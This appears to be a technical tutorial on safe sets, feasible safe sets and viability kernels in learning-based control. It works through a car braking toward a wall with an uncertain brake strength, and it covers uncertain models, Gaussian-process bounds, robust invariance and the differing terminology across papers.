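# Safe sets and feasible safe sets in learning-based control with uncertain models

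## Learning controllers, constraints and uncertain models

Learning-based control is the branch of control engineering that uses data to improve how a machine steers a physical system such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. The data can go into a model of the system, from which engineers derive a controller, or they can shape the controller directly. Reinforcement learning can work in the second way: an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. With either approach, the controller can run on real hardware for a long time before it performs well. Safe sets help keep the system safe during this period. A safe set is, roughly, a region of the system's possible conditions inside which the learner can act without interference, while a supervisor can override it at the edge. To draw the region, engineers have to predict what the system will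 do, using models that are never exactly right.

### States, actions and a car in front of a wall

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that one needs, along with the controller's next moves, to work out how the system will behave. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. The *action* is whatever the controller sets at each moment, such as pedal pressure or motor thrust. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state,

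$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$ and $u_k$ the action. In continuous time the rule gives a rate of change instead, $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. Control engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers use different words for much of this. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, wanted to give the two communities a common vocabulary, and they match the engineers' "input" and "controller" with the learners' "action" and "policy".

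A *constraint* is a condition that the state $x$ has to meet, usually written $g(x) \le 0$. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), a small drone learning to fly had to keep its altitude between 0 metres (the floor) and 2.8 metres (the ceiling). Actions have limits too, since a motor can deliver only so much thrust. An *admissible action* is one within the limits of the hardware.

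Here is a case small enough to work through by hand. A car is $p$ metres from a wall and approaches it at $v$ metres per second, so its state is the pair $(p, v)$. The constraint is that $p$ stays at or above zero. The controller can press the brake by a fraction $\beta$ between 0 and 1, or else accelerate by an amount $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 metres per second squared. While the car is moving,

$$\dot{p} = -v, \qquad \dot{v} = \alpha - b\beta,$$

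and once the brake has brought it to a halt, it stands still until it accelerates again. The car accelerates exactly as commanded, and its sensors report $p$ and $v$ without error. The trouble is $b$, the deceleration under full braking. The designers know only that $b$ lies between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. It is really 6, but they have no way of knowing that at the start.

Emergency braking is a common test problem in this field because one can derive the correct answer by hand and check results against it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it as a worked example, with a maximum deceleration of 10 metres per second squared. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), Hao, Liu and Xu test their algorithm on it and on harder control benchmarks. The problem is more complicated here because the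 brake's strength is uncertain.

Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which hold at every step, from probabilistic ones, which hold with at least a stated probability, and soft ones, which the agent has some incentive to meet. Much of reinforcement learning uses a constraint related to the soft kind, in which the agent must keep its expected total cost below a budget. A car that hits a wall on one approach in a thousand can stay within such a budget. Hao and colleagues add that an expected cost does not directly show whether the present action is pushing the system towards a violation, and that it provides less feedback as violations become rarer. Avoiding the wall calls for a hard constraint, and the car must be able to keep satisfying it. As Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a system can satisfy its constraints now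 and already be unable to avoid violating them later.

### Why nobody has checked the agent's actions

A learning agent chooses an action either because similar actions have earned high rewards before or to find out whether this one will. Neither reason is evidence that the action is safe. If the designers reward the car for reaching the wall fast and stopping close to it, the agent will tend to brake a little later each time, until it discovers the limit by hitting the wall. An engineer cannot rule this out by inspecting the policy beforehand. The policy is often a neural network, which is hard to interpret, and it changes with every update, so inspecting one version gives little assurance about later ones. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that while the dynamics are uncertain, so are the consequences of any action,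 and every interaction is an experiment that may end in catastrophe.

An agent can sometimes make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, accept that a high-fidelity simulator or a massive dataset removes the need for safe exploration, but they note that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars. Fisac and colleagues add that neural-network policies can be vulnerable to small differences between training and testing conditions, and some difference between a simulator and a machine is inevitable. Earlier demonstrations mostly avoided the problem by removing the danger. A trained pilot stood ready to take over an autonomous helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty track, and an aerobatic drone flew inside a safety net. Such precautions are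 adequate for demonstrations but of little use on a public road.

Designers need to know something about the system in advance. Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration is almost impossible with no model at all, because the only way to discover a dangerous transition is to undergo it. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge generally ill-posed. They assume a bound on the prior model's error and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. For a parked car, staying parked is such a policy. Prior knowledge typically comes as a nominal model, from physics or old data, plus an unknown remainder, and designers must choose how to represent that remainder.

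### Four descriptions of an uncertain model

An *uncertain model* gives a set of possible next states, or possible rates of change, for each state and action, instead of just one. The most direct way to build one is to add a *bounded disturbance* to the nominal model. Fisac and colleagues write $\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$, where $f$ is a known function and the disturbance $d$ represents everything they do not know. At each state $x$ they confine $d$ to a bounded set $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$. For the car under full braking, the model is $\dot{v} = -6 + d$, with $d$ anywhere between −2 and 2. They regard $d$ as a fixed but unknown function of the state, but their safety analysis treats it as an opponent who picks the worst value at every moment. A controller that can handle this opponent can also handle the real disturbance, as long as the bound is correct.

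The strength of the car's brake is a fixed but unknown number, so designers can describe the uncertainty with a *set of possible parameters*. They trust the form of the equations but know only that a constant $\theta$ lies in some set $\Theta$. For the car, $\Theta$ is the interval from 4 to 8. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) gives production tolerances and the unknown mass of an object that a robot lifts as typical sources of this uncertainty. In *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025), the set is a box or polytope that encloses all feasible values.

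Because $b$ is assumed constant, one measurement constrains it at every later time. Suppose a test stop shows a deceleration of 5.5, with a measurement error of at most 1. Then $b$ lies between 4.5 and 6.5. This method, called *set-membership identification*, intersects the old set of possible values with those consistent with each new measurement, so the set never grows. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) states this property as a lemma. The method relies on the equations being correct. If the brake fades as it heats up, no single $b$ describes it, and the interval from 4.5 to 6.5 may be wrong.

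One can always treat uncertainty in a model's parameters as a disturbance. For a linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, where the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are off by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, Schoellig and colleagues combine these errors and the noise into one term, $\tilde{w}_k = \Delta_A x_k + \Delta_B u_k + w_k$, and look for a set that contains it for all allowed states and actions. Standard methods for bounded disturbances then apply, but this approach discards the knowledge that $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the same at every step.

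Yang and colleagues define an uncertain model as a *set-valued map* $\hat{f}$, which takes a state and an action and returns a set of next states, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and brakes fully for half a second. If $b$ is 4, it ends up at 25.5 metres and 8 metres per second; if $b$ is 8, at 26 metres and 6 metres per second. The map returns these two states and every state on the line between them. The real car, with $b$ equal to 6, ends up at the midpoint, 25.75 metres and 7 metres per second. If the car instead accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, the map would return a single state, 24.75 metres and 11 metres per second, because the car accelerates exactly as commanded. The model's uncertainty therefore depends on the action, and in this example the outcome is uncertain for braking, the action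 that avoids the wall.

Yang and colleagues deliberately leave probabilities out of the set-valued map, because a strict constraint requires every state in the set to be acceptable, however unlikely it is. The set-valued map is also the most general of the four descriptions, since each of the others can be used to construct one.

The last recipe is *Gaussian process regression*, which suits the case where the designers do not trust any particular formula. They treat the unknown function as a random draw, such that its values at any finite number of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A function $k(x, x')$, the *kernel*, says how strongly the values at two points go together. A common choice makes the correlation fall off smoothly with distance, which amounts to assuming that the function is smooth. Given noisy measurements $y$ at some points, ordinary conditioning of Gaussians yields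 a mean and a variance at any new point $x_*$:

$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(y - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

Here $m$ is the prior mean (evaluated at the measured points when written without an argument), $K$ contains the kernel values among the measured points, $k_*$ contains the kernel values between the measured points and the new point, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the measurement noise variance. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation.

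Suppose the designers suspect that the brake's strength varies with speed. Before any test they expect 6 at every speed, with a standard deviation of 1, and they choose the kernel $\exp(-(v - v')^2/50)$. A test at 10 metres per second gives 5.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. With a single measurement, the matrix in the formulas is the number $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. At 10 metres per second the new mean is $6 - 0.5/1.25 = 5.6$ and the new variance is $1 - 1/1.25 = 0.2$, a standard deviation of about 0.45. At 20 metres per second the kernel value is only 0.135, so the test barely changes the estimate there, giving a mean of 5.95 and a standard deviation of 0.99.

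Taking the mean plus or minus $z$ standard deviations turns a Gaussian belief into a set. For 95% probability, $z$ is 1.96, which gives 4.72 to 6.48 at the tested speed and 4.00 to 7.89 at the untested one. Fisac and colleagues build their disturbance bound this way, with one interval for each component of $d$. They raise $z$ with the number of components so that the whole box still has the desired probability (for 95% with two components, $z$ is about 2.24). Because a Gaussian gives every value some probability density, cutting it off at $z$ standard deviations is a decision to ignore unlikely values that are still possible.

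### When the sets contain the truth

These sets are useful only if they contain the real system. Yang and colleagues call an uncertain model *well-calibrated* if, for every state and action, the set it returns contains the state that the real system would go to, that is, $f(x,u) \in \hat{f}(x,u)$ for all $x$ and $u$. Then, if every state in the set is acceptable, the real one is too. For the car, the interval from 4 to 8 is well-calibrated, and an interval from 6.5 to 8 would not be. The property is easy to satisfy with a very wide interval, such as 0 to 100, but that interval also allows for a brake that does nothing.

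With Gaussian processes the word takes on a weaker meaning, containment with high probability, and even that takes more than the 1.96 above. That figure gives 95% at each speed separately. A car passes through many speeds, and the chance that the true curve leaves the band somewhere is larger than 5%. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) used wider bands that hold everywhere at once, and Vignola and colleagues state a version of the same result. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true dynamics stay within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of the mean, for all states and actions and throughout learning, where

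$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln (d_x/\delta)\right)}.$$

In this formula, $d_x$ is the number of state components, and $\gamma$ measures the most information the data gathered so far could have provided. $B$ bounds the size of the gap between the prior model and the truth, measured in the kernel's norm, which roughly speaking grows as the gap gets larger or more jagged. For example, if $B = 2$, $\gamma = 5$, $d_x = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, then $\beta_n$ is about 6.2, and the band is more than three times as wide as the 95% band.

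The bound $B$ usually has no rigorous justification. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that engineers currently cannot derive it from the kind of knowledge they typically have, and that numerical experiments with an invalid bound produced significant safety violations. Scampicchio and colleagues describe the choice of the multiplier as typically heuristic, though often very useful in practice. According to *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), the heuristics in use invalidate all safety guarantees.

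The kernel can also be wrong. Schoellig and colleagues fit a rippled stretch of terrain from measurements with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process with well-chosen settings correctly gave a wider band across the gap. With the wrong settings, the mean was inaccurate and the band was too narrow. Simpler descriptions seem to have a real advantage here, because a brake manufacturer can defend "between 4 and 8" with test records, while it is much harder to see what evidence would support a value of $B$.

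The width of the sets also determines how much the agent may do. Fisac and colleagues want the bound to be tight, because a tighter bound gives the learner more freedom, but wide enough to capture the real dynamics, because otherwise the guarantee may not apply to the real system. The aim is therefore to give the agent as much freedom as knowledge of the system permits. If the car's brake is known only to be between 4 and 8, the car may approach the wall only as fast, and brake only as late, as a brake of 4 allows, even though its actual brake is stronger and would let it brake later.

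## Safe now and able to stay safe: the two sets defined

Suppose for now that the designers know the car's brake exactly: full pressure slows it by 6 metres per second squared. The car is 20 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second. It has not hit the wall yet, but it will, whatever the controller does with the pedals. Some authors would call this state safe because it violates no constraint yet, while others would call it unsafe because a violation is now unavoidable. Both usages are precise, and they define different sets of states.

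### Containment and return

The *safe state set* contains every state that violates no constraint at this moment. In symbols,

$$C = \{x : h(x) \le 0\},$$

where $h$ plays the part that $g$ played above. (Papers on feasibility tend to write $h$ for the constraints that come with the task and to keep $g$ for checks that the designers add.) If there are several constraints, $h$ can be the largest of the constraint functions. For the car, $h$ is $-p$, so $C$ contains every state with $p \ge 0$, at any speed. One can tell whether a state belongs to $C$ without any model of the dynamics.

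A *feasible safe set* is a set $S$ of states that meets two conditions:

1. *Containment*: every state in $S$ is also in $C$.
2. *Return*: for every state $x$ in $S$, there is an admissible action $u$ such that $f(x, u)$ is in $S$ again.

Together, the containment and return conditions make it possible to satisfy the constraints forever. From any state in $S$, some action leads to another state in $S$, this can be repeated without end, and no state in $S$ violates a constraint. Control engineers call a set that meets the return condition *controlled invariant* or *control invariant*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, gives "viable" as a synonym. In continuous time there is no next state, so the return condition instead requires a control signal, within the actuator limits, that keeps the state in $S$ at all later times. In *SafeSpace*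 (2026), Ong, van Wijk and colleagues use this version and call a set safe if it is control invariant and lies inside the constraint set.

Neither condition is enough alone. The car's safe state set trivially satisfies containment but fails the return condition, since a car 1 metre from the wall at 20 metres per second leaves the set whatever action it takes. The set of all conceivable states, including those behind the wall, satisfies return but not containment. The return condition requires only one suitable action per state. A learning agent inside $S$ may still pick a different action and leave, so a supervisor has to monitor it.

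### Why a largest one exists

Many sets can meet the two conditions for the same system. One is the set of all states in which the car stands still in front of the wall. The union $U$ of any collection of feasible safe sets also meets both conditions. Any state $x$ in $U$ belongs to at least one set $S$ in the collection. Since $S$ lies inside $C$, so does $x$. Since $S$ meets the return condition, some admissible action takes $x$ to a state in $S$, which is part of $U$.

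The union of all feasible safe sets is itself a feasible safe set, by the same argument, and it contains every other one. It is called the *maximal feasible safe set*, or more usually in mathematics, the *viability kernel*. It can be empty. *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (2015), which studies systems subject to a disturbance, notes that for some bounds on the control and the disturbance no safe set exists, and that if one exists, there is a largest one.

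The viability kernel is also the set of all states from which some sequence of admissible actions satisfies the constraints forever, which is often easier to picture. Call this set $K$. Every state in $K$ satisfies the constraints now, and after the first action of its sequence the remaining actions still work, so the next state is in $K$ too. Hence $K$ is a feasible safe set. It contains every other feasible safe set, because the two conditions guarantee such a sequence from each state in a feasible safe set.

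The intersection of two feasible safe sets may not itself be a feasible safe set. Suppose the car also has to keep its brakes from overheating, and they are already hot. At 35 metres and 20 metres per second, hard braking avoids the wall and gentle braking avoids the overheating, so the state belongs to a feasible safe set for each constraint separately. But no single action does both, so the car will violate one of the constraints. A designer who certifies each constraint separately therefore has not shown that the car can satisfy both from every state in the overlap. Ong and colleagues mention this difficulty for controllers that combine several constraints, since the conditions have to hold simultaneously.

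### The car's maximal feasible safe set

A car that brakes fully from speed $v$ travels $v^2/12$ metres before it stops. It is therefore natural to guess that the maximal feasible safe set is

$$S^* = \{(p, v) : p \ge v^2/12\}.$$

To confirm this, define the margin $m = p - v^2/12$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. While the car is moving, the margin changes at the rate

$$\dot{m} = -v - \tfrac{1}{6}\, v \dot{v}.$$

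Under full braking, $\dot{v}$ is −6 and the two terms cancel, so the margin stays constant. A car that starts with a margin of zero or more can therefore keep that margin until it stops. Since $p$ is never smaller than $m$, the car stays in front of the wall, so $S^*$ meets both conditions.

It is also the largest such set. Any other action gives a $\dot{v}$ above −6, which shrinks the margin, so no action can make a negative margin positive. If a car has a negative margin and has not yet reached the wall, then $p \ge 0$, so $v^2$ is at least $-12m$. The car therefore keeps moving towards the wall at no less than a fixed speed until it reaches it.

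At 20 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the car needs $400/12$, or about 33.3, metres to stop, so the margin is about −13.3 metres. With full braking, it reaches the wall after 1.2 seconds at $\sqrt{160}$, or about 12.6, metres per second. The boundary of $S^*$ is a parabola, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance needed. At 10 metres per second, about 8.3 metres is enough. States between the parabola and the wall belong to the safe state set, but the car cannot avoid hitting the wall from any of them.

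The margin is a simple example of a *safety value function*, a function of the state whose sign shows whether the state lies in the feasible safe set. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines its safety value function as the worst value that $h$ ever takes under the policy that keeps this worst value as low as possible. For the car it is $v^2/12 - p$, the margin with its sign reversed. At 20 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, it equals 13.3, the number of metres past the wall's position at which the car would stop if the wall were not solid. With the opposite sign convention, such a function never exceeds the value of the constraint itself, as Derajić (2026) observes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. It therefore equals the constraint value minus a nonnegative correction for the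 dynamics. For the car, the constraint value is the distance to the wall and the correction is the braking distance.

### One policy or the best policy

A policy may violate the constraints from a state where a better policy would satisfy them. Yu and colleagues define the feasible set of a policy $\pi$ as the states from which $\pi$ satisfies the constraints at every step, and the *largest feasible set* as the states from which at least one policy does. By the second description above, the largest feasible set is the viability kernel.

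A policy that always presses the brake halfway slows the car at 3 metres per second squared and needs $v^2/6$ metres to stop it, so the policy's feasible set is $p \ge v^2/6$. At 30 metres and 15 metres per second, the car needs 37.5 metres to stop and crashes, although full braking would have stopped it in less than 19. A policy that never brakes or accelerates has an even smaller feasible set, which contains only stationary cars. Both sets are feasible safe sets, because the policy's action always leads to another state from which the policy succeeds. So when an agent crashes during training, a different policy may have been able to avoid the crash from the same starting state.

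For this reason, in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) require the final policy's feasible region to equal the maximum one, and look for the highest reward only among policies that achieve this. Such policies can still perform very differently. Braking fully at all times meets the requirement, and so does driving as fast as possible until the margin reaches zero and braking fully from then on.

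Some papers use the same vocabulary with a softer constraint behind it. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, call a state feasible if some policy keeps the expected discounted cost from that state within a budget. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a budget of 0.1, a single collision that costs 1 fits the budget as long as it happens at least 230 steps from now. Only a budget of zero turns this into the strict notion. Their illustration is again emergency braking, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and hence a boundary at $v^2/10$. (The caption has the inequality the wrong way round, so that it describes the states that end in a crash.)

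### Passing today's check and every later one

A controller usually cannot examine an infinite future at each step, so it applies a check to a few predicted steps and picks an action that passes. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines two properties of a state relative to such a check. A state is *initially feasible* if some policy passes the check from there. It is *endlessly feasible* if it is initially feasible and, at this step and every later one, any policy that passes the check leads to another initially feasible state.

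The tutorial's example of a state that is feasible at first but not forever is a car that follows another too fast, under a check that only requires a positive gap at the next step. The same thing happens in front of the wall. Suppose the controller acts every half second and checks only that $p$ will be at least zero half a second later. At 20 metres and 20 metres per second, full braking leads to 10.75 metres and 17 metres per second, which passes. Another half second of full braking leads to 3 metres and 14 metres per second, which also passes. Now, 1 second after the start, every action takes the car into the wall, and the controller finds for the first time that no action passes its check.

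Because of the word "every" in its definition, endless feasibility can exclude even a harmless state, such as a car parked 1 metre from the wall. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, it is 0.75 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second. After another half second at the same acceleration, it is exactly at the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Both moves pass the check, but the car then collides at the next step whatever the controller does. So the parked car belongs to the maximal feasible safe set but is not endlessly feasible under this check, which is too lenient to prevent the collision.

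The definition covers every policy because which permitted action an optimiser will choose depends on the reward and can't be known in advance. Model predictive control, where a controller plans several steps ahead at every step and carries out only the first, has a related notion called *persistent feasibility*. The tutorial notes that persistent feasibility is weaker in that it typically requires only that some suitable action exist.

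Suppose the check instead requires the car to satisfy $p \ge v^2/12$ both now and at the next step. Full braking passes this check from every state in $S^*$, so all of $S^*$ is initially feasible. No action that passes the check leaves $S^*$, so all of $S^*$ is also endlessly feasible. The tutorial recommends that designers aim for this situation. It defines the *maximum endlessly feasible region* as the union of the endlessly feasible regions under all possible checks, and proves that a state belongs to this region exactly when some policy can satisfy the real constraints from there forever. This region does not depend on the choice of check, and it is again the viability kernel.

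### A guarantee is not yet an invariant set

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a feasible region as any set of feasible states, that is, any subset of the viability kernel. This is a weaker notion than a feasible safe set. For example, a feasible region could contain only the state of 30 metres and 10 metres per second. The car can stop from there with more than 20 metres to spare, so safety is guaranteed. But because the car is moving, it leaves the set at once. A supervisor given only this set has no information about the next state, so it cannot determine whether the agent may continue.

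The supervisor can still keep the system safe if it also has a backup controller. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* defines a set as safe if a backup law is available with which a safe control policy ensures that the constraints hold. Adding all the states that the system passes through under the backup controller makes the set invariant, because, as Ong and colleagues note, the states along such a trajectory form a control invariant set. For the car, full braking from 10 metres per second at 30 metres from the wall traces part of a parabola that ends with the car parked 21.7 metres from the wall. The states on this curve meet both conditions, so they form a feasible safe set.

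It is nearly useless for learning, though, because any action except full braking takes the car off the curve. In the interior of $S^*$, the car can do anything for a while. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) quantifies this difference in freedom. It calls a state-action pair viable if the action leads into the viability kernel, and measures how large the set of viable actions is in each state. Its example is a small spaceship game in which state 5 is a crash and state 4 has not failed yet but cannot avoid failing. Yang and colleagues, who describe uncertain models as set-valued maps, likewise define their "feasible zone" over state-action pairs. This suits exploration, since an agent needs to know which actions it may try as well as which states it may be in.

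In a stochastic system, a set can also carry a safety guarantee without being invariant, even when the model is perfectly known. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) defines the *probabilistic safe set* at level $\delta$ as the states from which some policy satisfies the constraints forever with probability at least $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$, this is the almost-sure version of the viability kernel. Below 1, the system need not stay in the set. If the best policy from some state succeeds with probability 0.95, the system violates a constraint in 5% of cases and so leaves the set. A level of 0.95 therefore applies to whole runs that start in the set, and does not guarantee that the probability of staying safe will still be at least 0.95 some steps later.

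### What different papers call the two sets

The literature has no fixed definition of "feasible safe set". The nearest established term, "safe feasible set", means something else. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) defines it as a set of decisions that, with a stated probability, all satisfy a constraint involving an unknown quantity. For the car, this would be a range of brake pressures, but the definition does not require that a good pressure still exist at the next step.

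The common shorter phrase "safe set" has two meanings. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses it for the states that satisfy the constraint now. Because limited actuators may make it impossible to stay in that set, the paper introduces an "inner safe set" in which staying is possible. Other works use "safe set" for the inner set. The table matches the terms in seven works to these two sets.

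| Work | Safe state set | Feasible safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | constraint set | safe set (the maximal one, allowing for disturbances) |
| *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* | constraint set | safe set; the largest is the viability kernel |
| Ong and colleagues | constraint set | safe set; the largest is the viability kernel |
| *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* | safe set | inner safe set |
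| Yu and colleagues | safe set | feasible set of a policy; largest feasible set |
| Hao and colleagues | safe set | policy-dependent feasible set |
| *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | constrained set | endlessly feasible region; maximum endlessly feasible region |

Two 2026 papers, one by Ong and colleagues and the other by Hao and colleagues, use "safe set" with opposite meanings. Reinforcement learning papers tend to use the momentary meaning and control papers the lasting one, but the work on input constraints is a control paper that uses the momentary one, so it is best to check the definition in each paper. A reader who took the safe set of Hao and colleagues for the region in which the car can stay safe would wrongly include the state at 20 metres and 20 metres per second.

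"Feasible" is also ambiguous. In optimisation, a problem is feasible if it has a solution, and *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses the term "feasible set" in connection with its planning problem. It also has a "terminal safe set", where the plan must end, and an "overall safe set", which typically grows when the other two sets do.

### A gap, a deadline and an off switch

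Two states can belong to the same feasible safe set even if the system cannot travel safely from one to the other. Suppose the car must also stay off a railway crossing that lies between 40 and 45 metres from the wall. The maximal feasible safe set now has two separate parts. In the first, the car has not yet reached the crossing and can stop before it ($p \ge 45 + v^2/12$). In the second, the car has passed the crossing and can stop before the wall ($v^2/12 \le p \le 40$). Both parts satisfy both conditions of the definition, but a car that starts in the first cannot reach the second without driving onto the crossing.

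Ong and colleagues point out that a safety filter built for one set confines the system to its initial region. They develop a way to unite several certified regions into one and try it on two spacecraft problems. Such a method removes gaps that exist only because each region was certified separately, but the system still has to cross from one region to another. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2018) addresses travel by defining which states a robot can safely reach from a given set, and from which states it can safely reach that set. It then requires every future state to be "live" as well as viable.

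Checking only at discrete steps can also miss a car passing over the crossing. A car at 45.5 metres that coasts at 12 metres per second is at 39.5 metres half a second later. Neither position is on the crossing, so a check at those two moments finds no violation. The next-state version of the return condition therefore allows the car to pass over the crossing between checks. Ong and colleagues also evaluate their constraints at sampled times, and they explicitly assume that constraints satisfied at the samples are satisfied in between.

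The return condition requires safety forever, which is more than a finite task needs. If the car has only $T$ seconds left to run, it only has to avoid reaching the wall within that time. At 20 metres per second, it needs 17 metres with 1 second left, 28 metres with 2 seconds left and 33 metres with 3. With about 3.3 seconds or more left, it needs the full 33.3 metres, since it can stop completely in that time. The safe set therefore depends on the time remaining. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) likewise uses one set for each step, containing the states where every action can lead to a violation by the end of the task. A policy that avoids violations exists exactly when the initial state is outside the set for the first step. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses the term "$T$-step safe set" for a similar notion.

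The original definition covers this case if we include the remaining time in the state and add a "finished" state that satisfies all constraints. But this is only right if nothing matters after the deadline. If the car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second with 1 second left, it completes its task without a violation and hits the wall about a quarter of a second later.

Systems with an off switch still need this analysis, because switching off is one more admissible action and its safety depends on the state it leads to. If a stationary machine stays where it is without power and breaks no constraint there, that state alone is a feasible safe set. The difficulty is reaching it safely. A car whose brakes need power rolls on into the wall if someone switches it off at speed. If loss of power applies the brakes fully, switching off is the same as an emergency stop and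 works from exactly the states in $S^*$. The small drone that had to stay above the floor must land before its motors are cut, because from a height of 1 metre it would drop and hit the floor at about 4.4 metres per second.

An off switch therefore gives the system a safe state to reach, and the feasible safe set consists of the states from which the system can get there without violating a constraint on the way. Ong and colleagues similarly define an *implicit safe set* as the states from which a given backup controller reaches a known safe set within a fixed time while satisfying the constraints throughout. If the known safe set is all parked states and the backup controller brakes fully with a limit of 2 seconds, the implicit set contains the states of $S^*$ with speeds up to 12 metres per second. A car at 60 metres and 15 metres per second is outside this set because it needs 2.5 seconds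 to stop, although it would stop with more than 40 metres to spare.

The implicit set is a *certified set*, the part of the maximal feasible safe set that a particular method can prove safe. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) likewise distinguishes a "known safe" set from the maximal one. The system may recover or fail from the region between the known safe and known unsafe states, depending on the control. The car at 60 metres is in that region for the 2-second calculation.

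## The feasible safe set when the model is uncertain

The car's designers know only that its braking deceleration $b$ lies between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, and they must decide where the agent may drive before they learn more. If they use the boundary calculated for $b = 6$ but the true value is 4, a car that waits until that boundary to brake will hit the wall. They need a set of states from which the car can stop whatever the true value of $b$.

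### One action for every outcome

With an uncertain model $\hat f$, the containment condition stays the same and the return condition becomes stricter. For every state $x$ in $S$, there must be an admissible action $u$ such that

$$\hat f(x,u) \subseteq S.$$

The same action has to work for every next state in the model's set. For continuous time, Fisac and colleagues call a set *robust controlled invariant* if some feedback policy, which picks the action from the current state, keeps every possible trajectory that starts in the set inside it for all time. Their "safe set" is the largest such set within the safe state set, so it is the maximal feasible safe set for the uncertain model.

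For the car, this set is $p \ge v^2/8$, because the car needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop with the weakest brake. Under full braking, the margin $p - v^2/8$ changes at the rate $v(b/4 - 1)$. This rate is never negative when $b$ is at least 4, so the car stays in the set. From any state outside the set, a brake of 4 cannot stop the car in time. At 20 metres per second, the car must be at least 50 metres from the wall, although the real car would stop in 33.3 metres. At 33.3 metres from the wall, the agent may drive at no more than 16.3 metres per second.

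The order of the quantifiers in the definition matters because a single action must work for every possible model. Suppose a cart on a track must stay within 1 metre of the centre. At each step its offset $x$ doubles, and a motor then shifts it by $u$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The motor may be wired backwards, so the next offset is $2x + su$, where $s$ is either 1 or −1. For each wiring, the action $u = -sx$ keeps the cart where it is. But no single action works for both wirings unless the cart is exactly at the centre, because every action at least doubles the cart's distance from the centre under one of them. If the quantifiers were reversed, the designers would certify every position within 1 metre of the centre, although the robust set contains only the centre.

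That single point is too pessimistic. From an offset of 0.4, the controller could apply $u = 0.1$ and learn the wiring from whether the cart lands at 0.9 or 0.7. It could then hold the cart there. The same test works from any offset below 0.5. The robust definition does not account for this because the set-valued map treats each step separately, as if the wiring could change between steps. This does not shrink the car's feasible set, since the car's worst case is the same brake of 4 throughout.

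### A game against the disturbance

Fisac and colleagues compute the maximal set by treating safety as a two-player game. The controller picks the action $u$ to try to keep the state within the constraints, while its opponent picks the disturbance $d$ from the bounded set $\hat{\mathcal D}(x)$ to try to drive the state out. They define a function $l(x)$ that is nonnegative exactly where the state satisfies the constraints. For the car, $l$ is the distance $p$. The score of a trajectory $\xi$ is the lowest value of $l$ along it, so a single violation makes the score negative.

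The disturbance plays a *nonanticipative strategy* $\beta$, a rule that turns the controller's actions into disturbances and can use only what the controller has done up to the present moment. The value of the game is

$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\ \sup_{u}\ \inf_{t \ge 0}\ l(\xi(t)).$$

This is the safety value function again, but for an uncertain model and with the opposite sign convention, so positive values are safe. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the *discriminating kernel*, a term from viability theory for the set of states from which, for every strategy $\beta$, some control signal keeps the trajectory within the constraints forever. Fisac and colleagues note that this set equals the maximal robust set.

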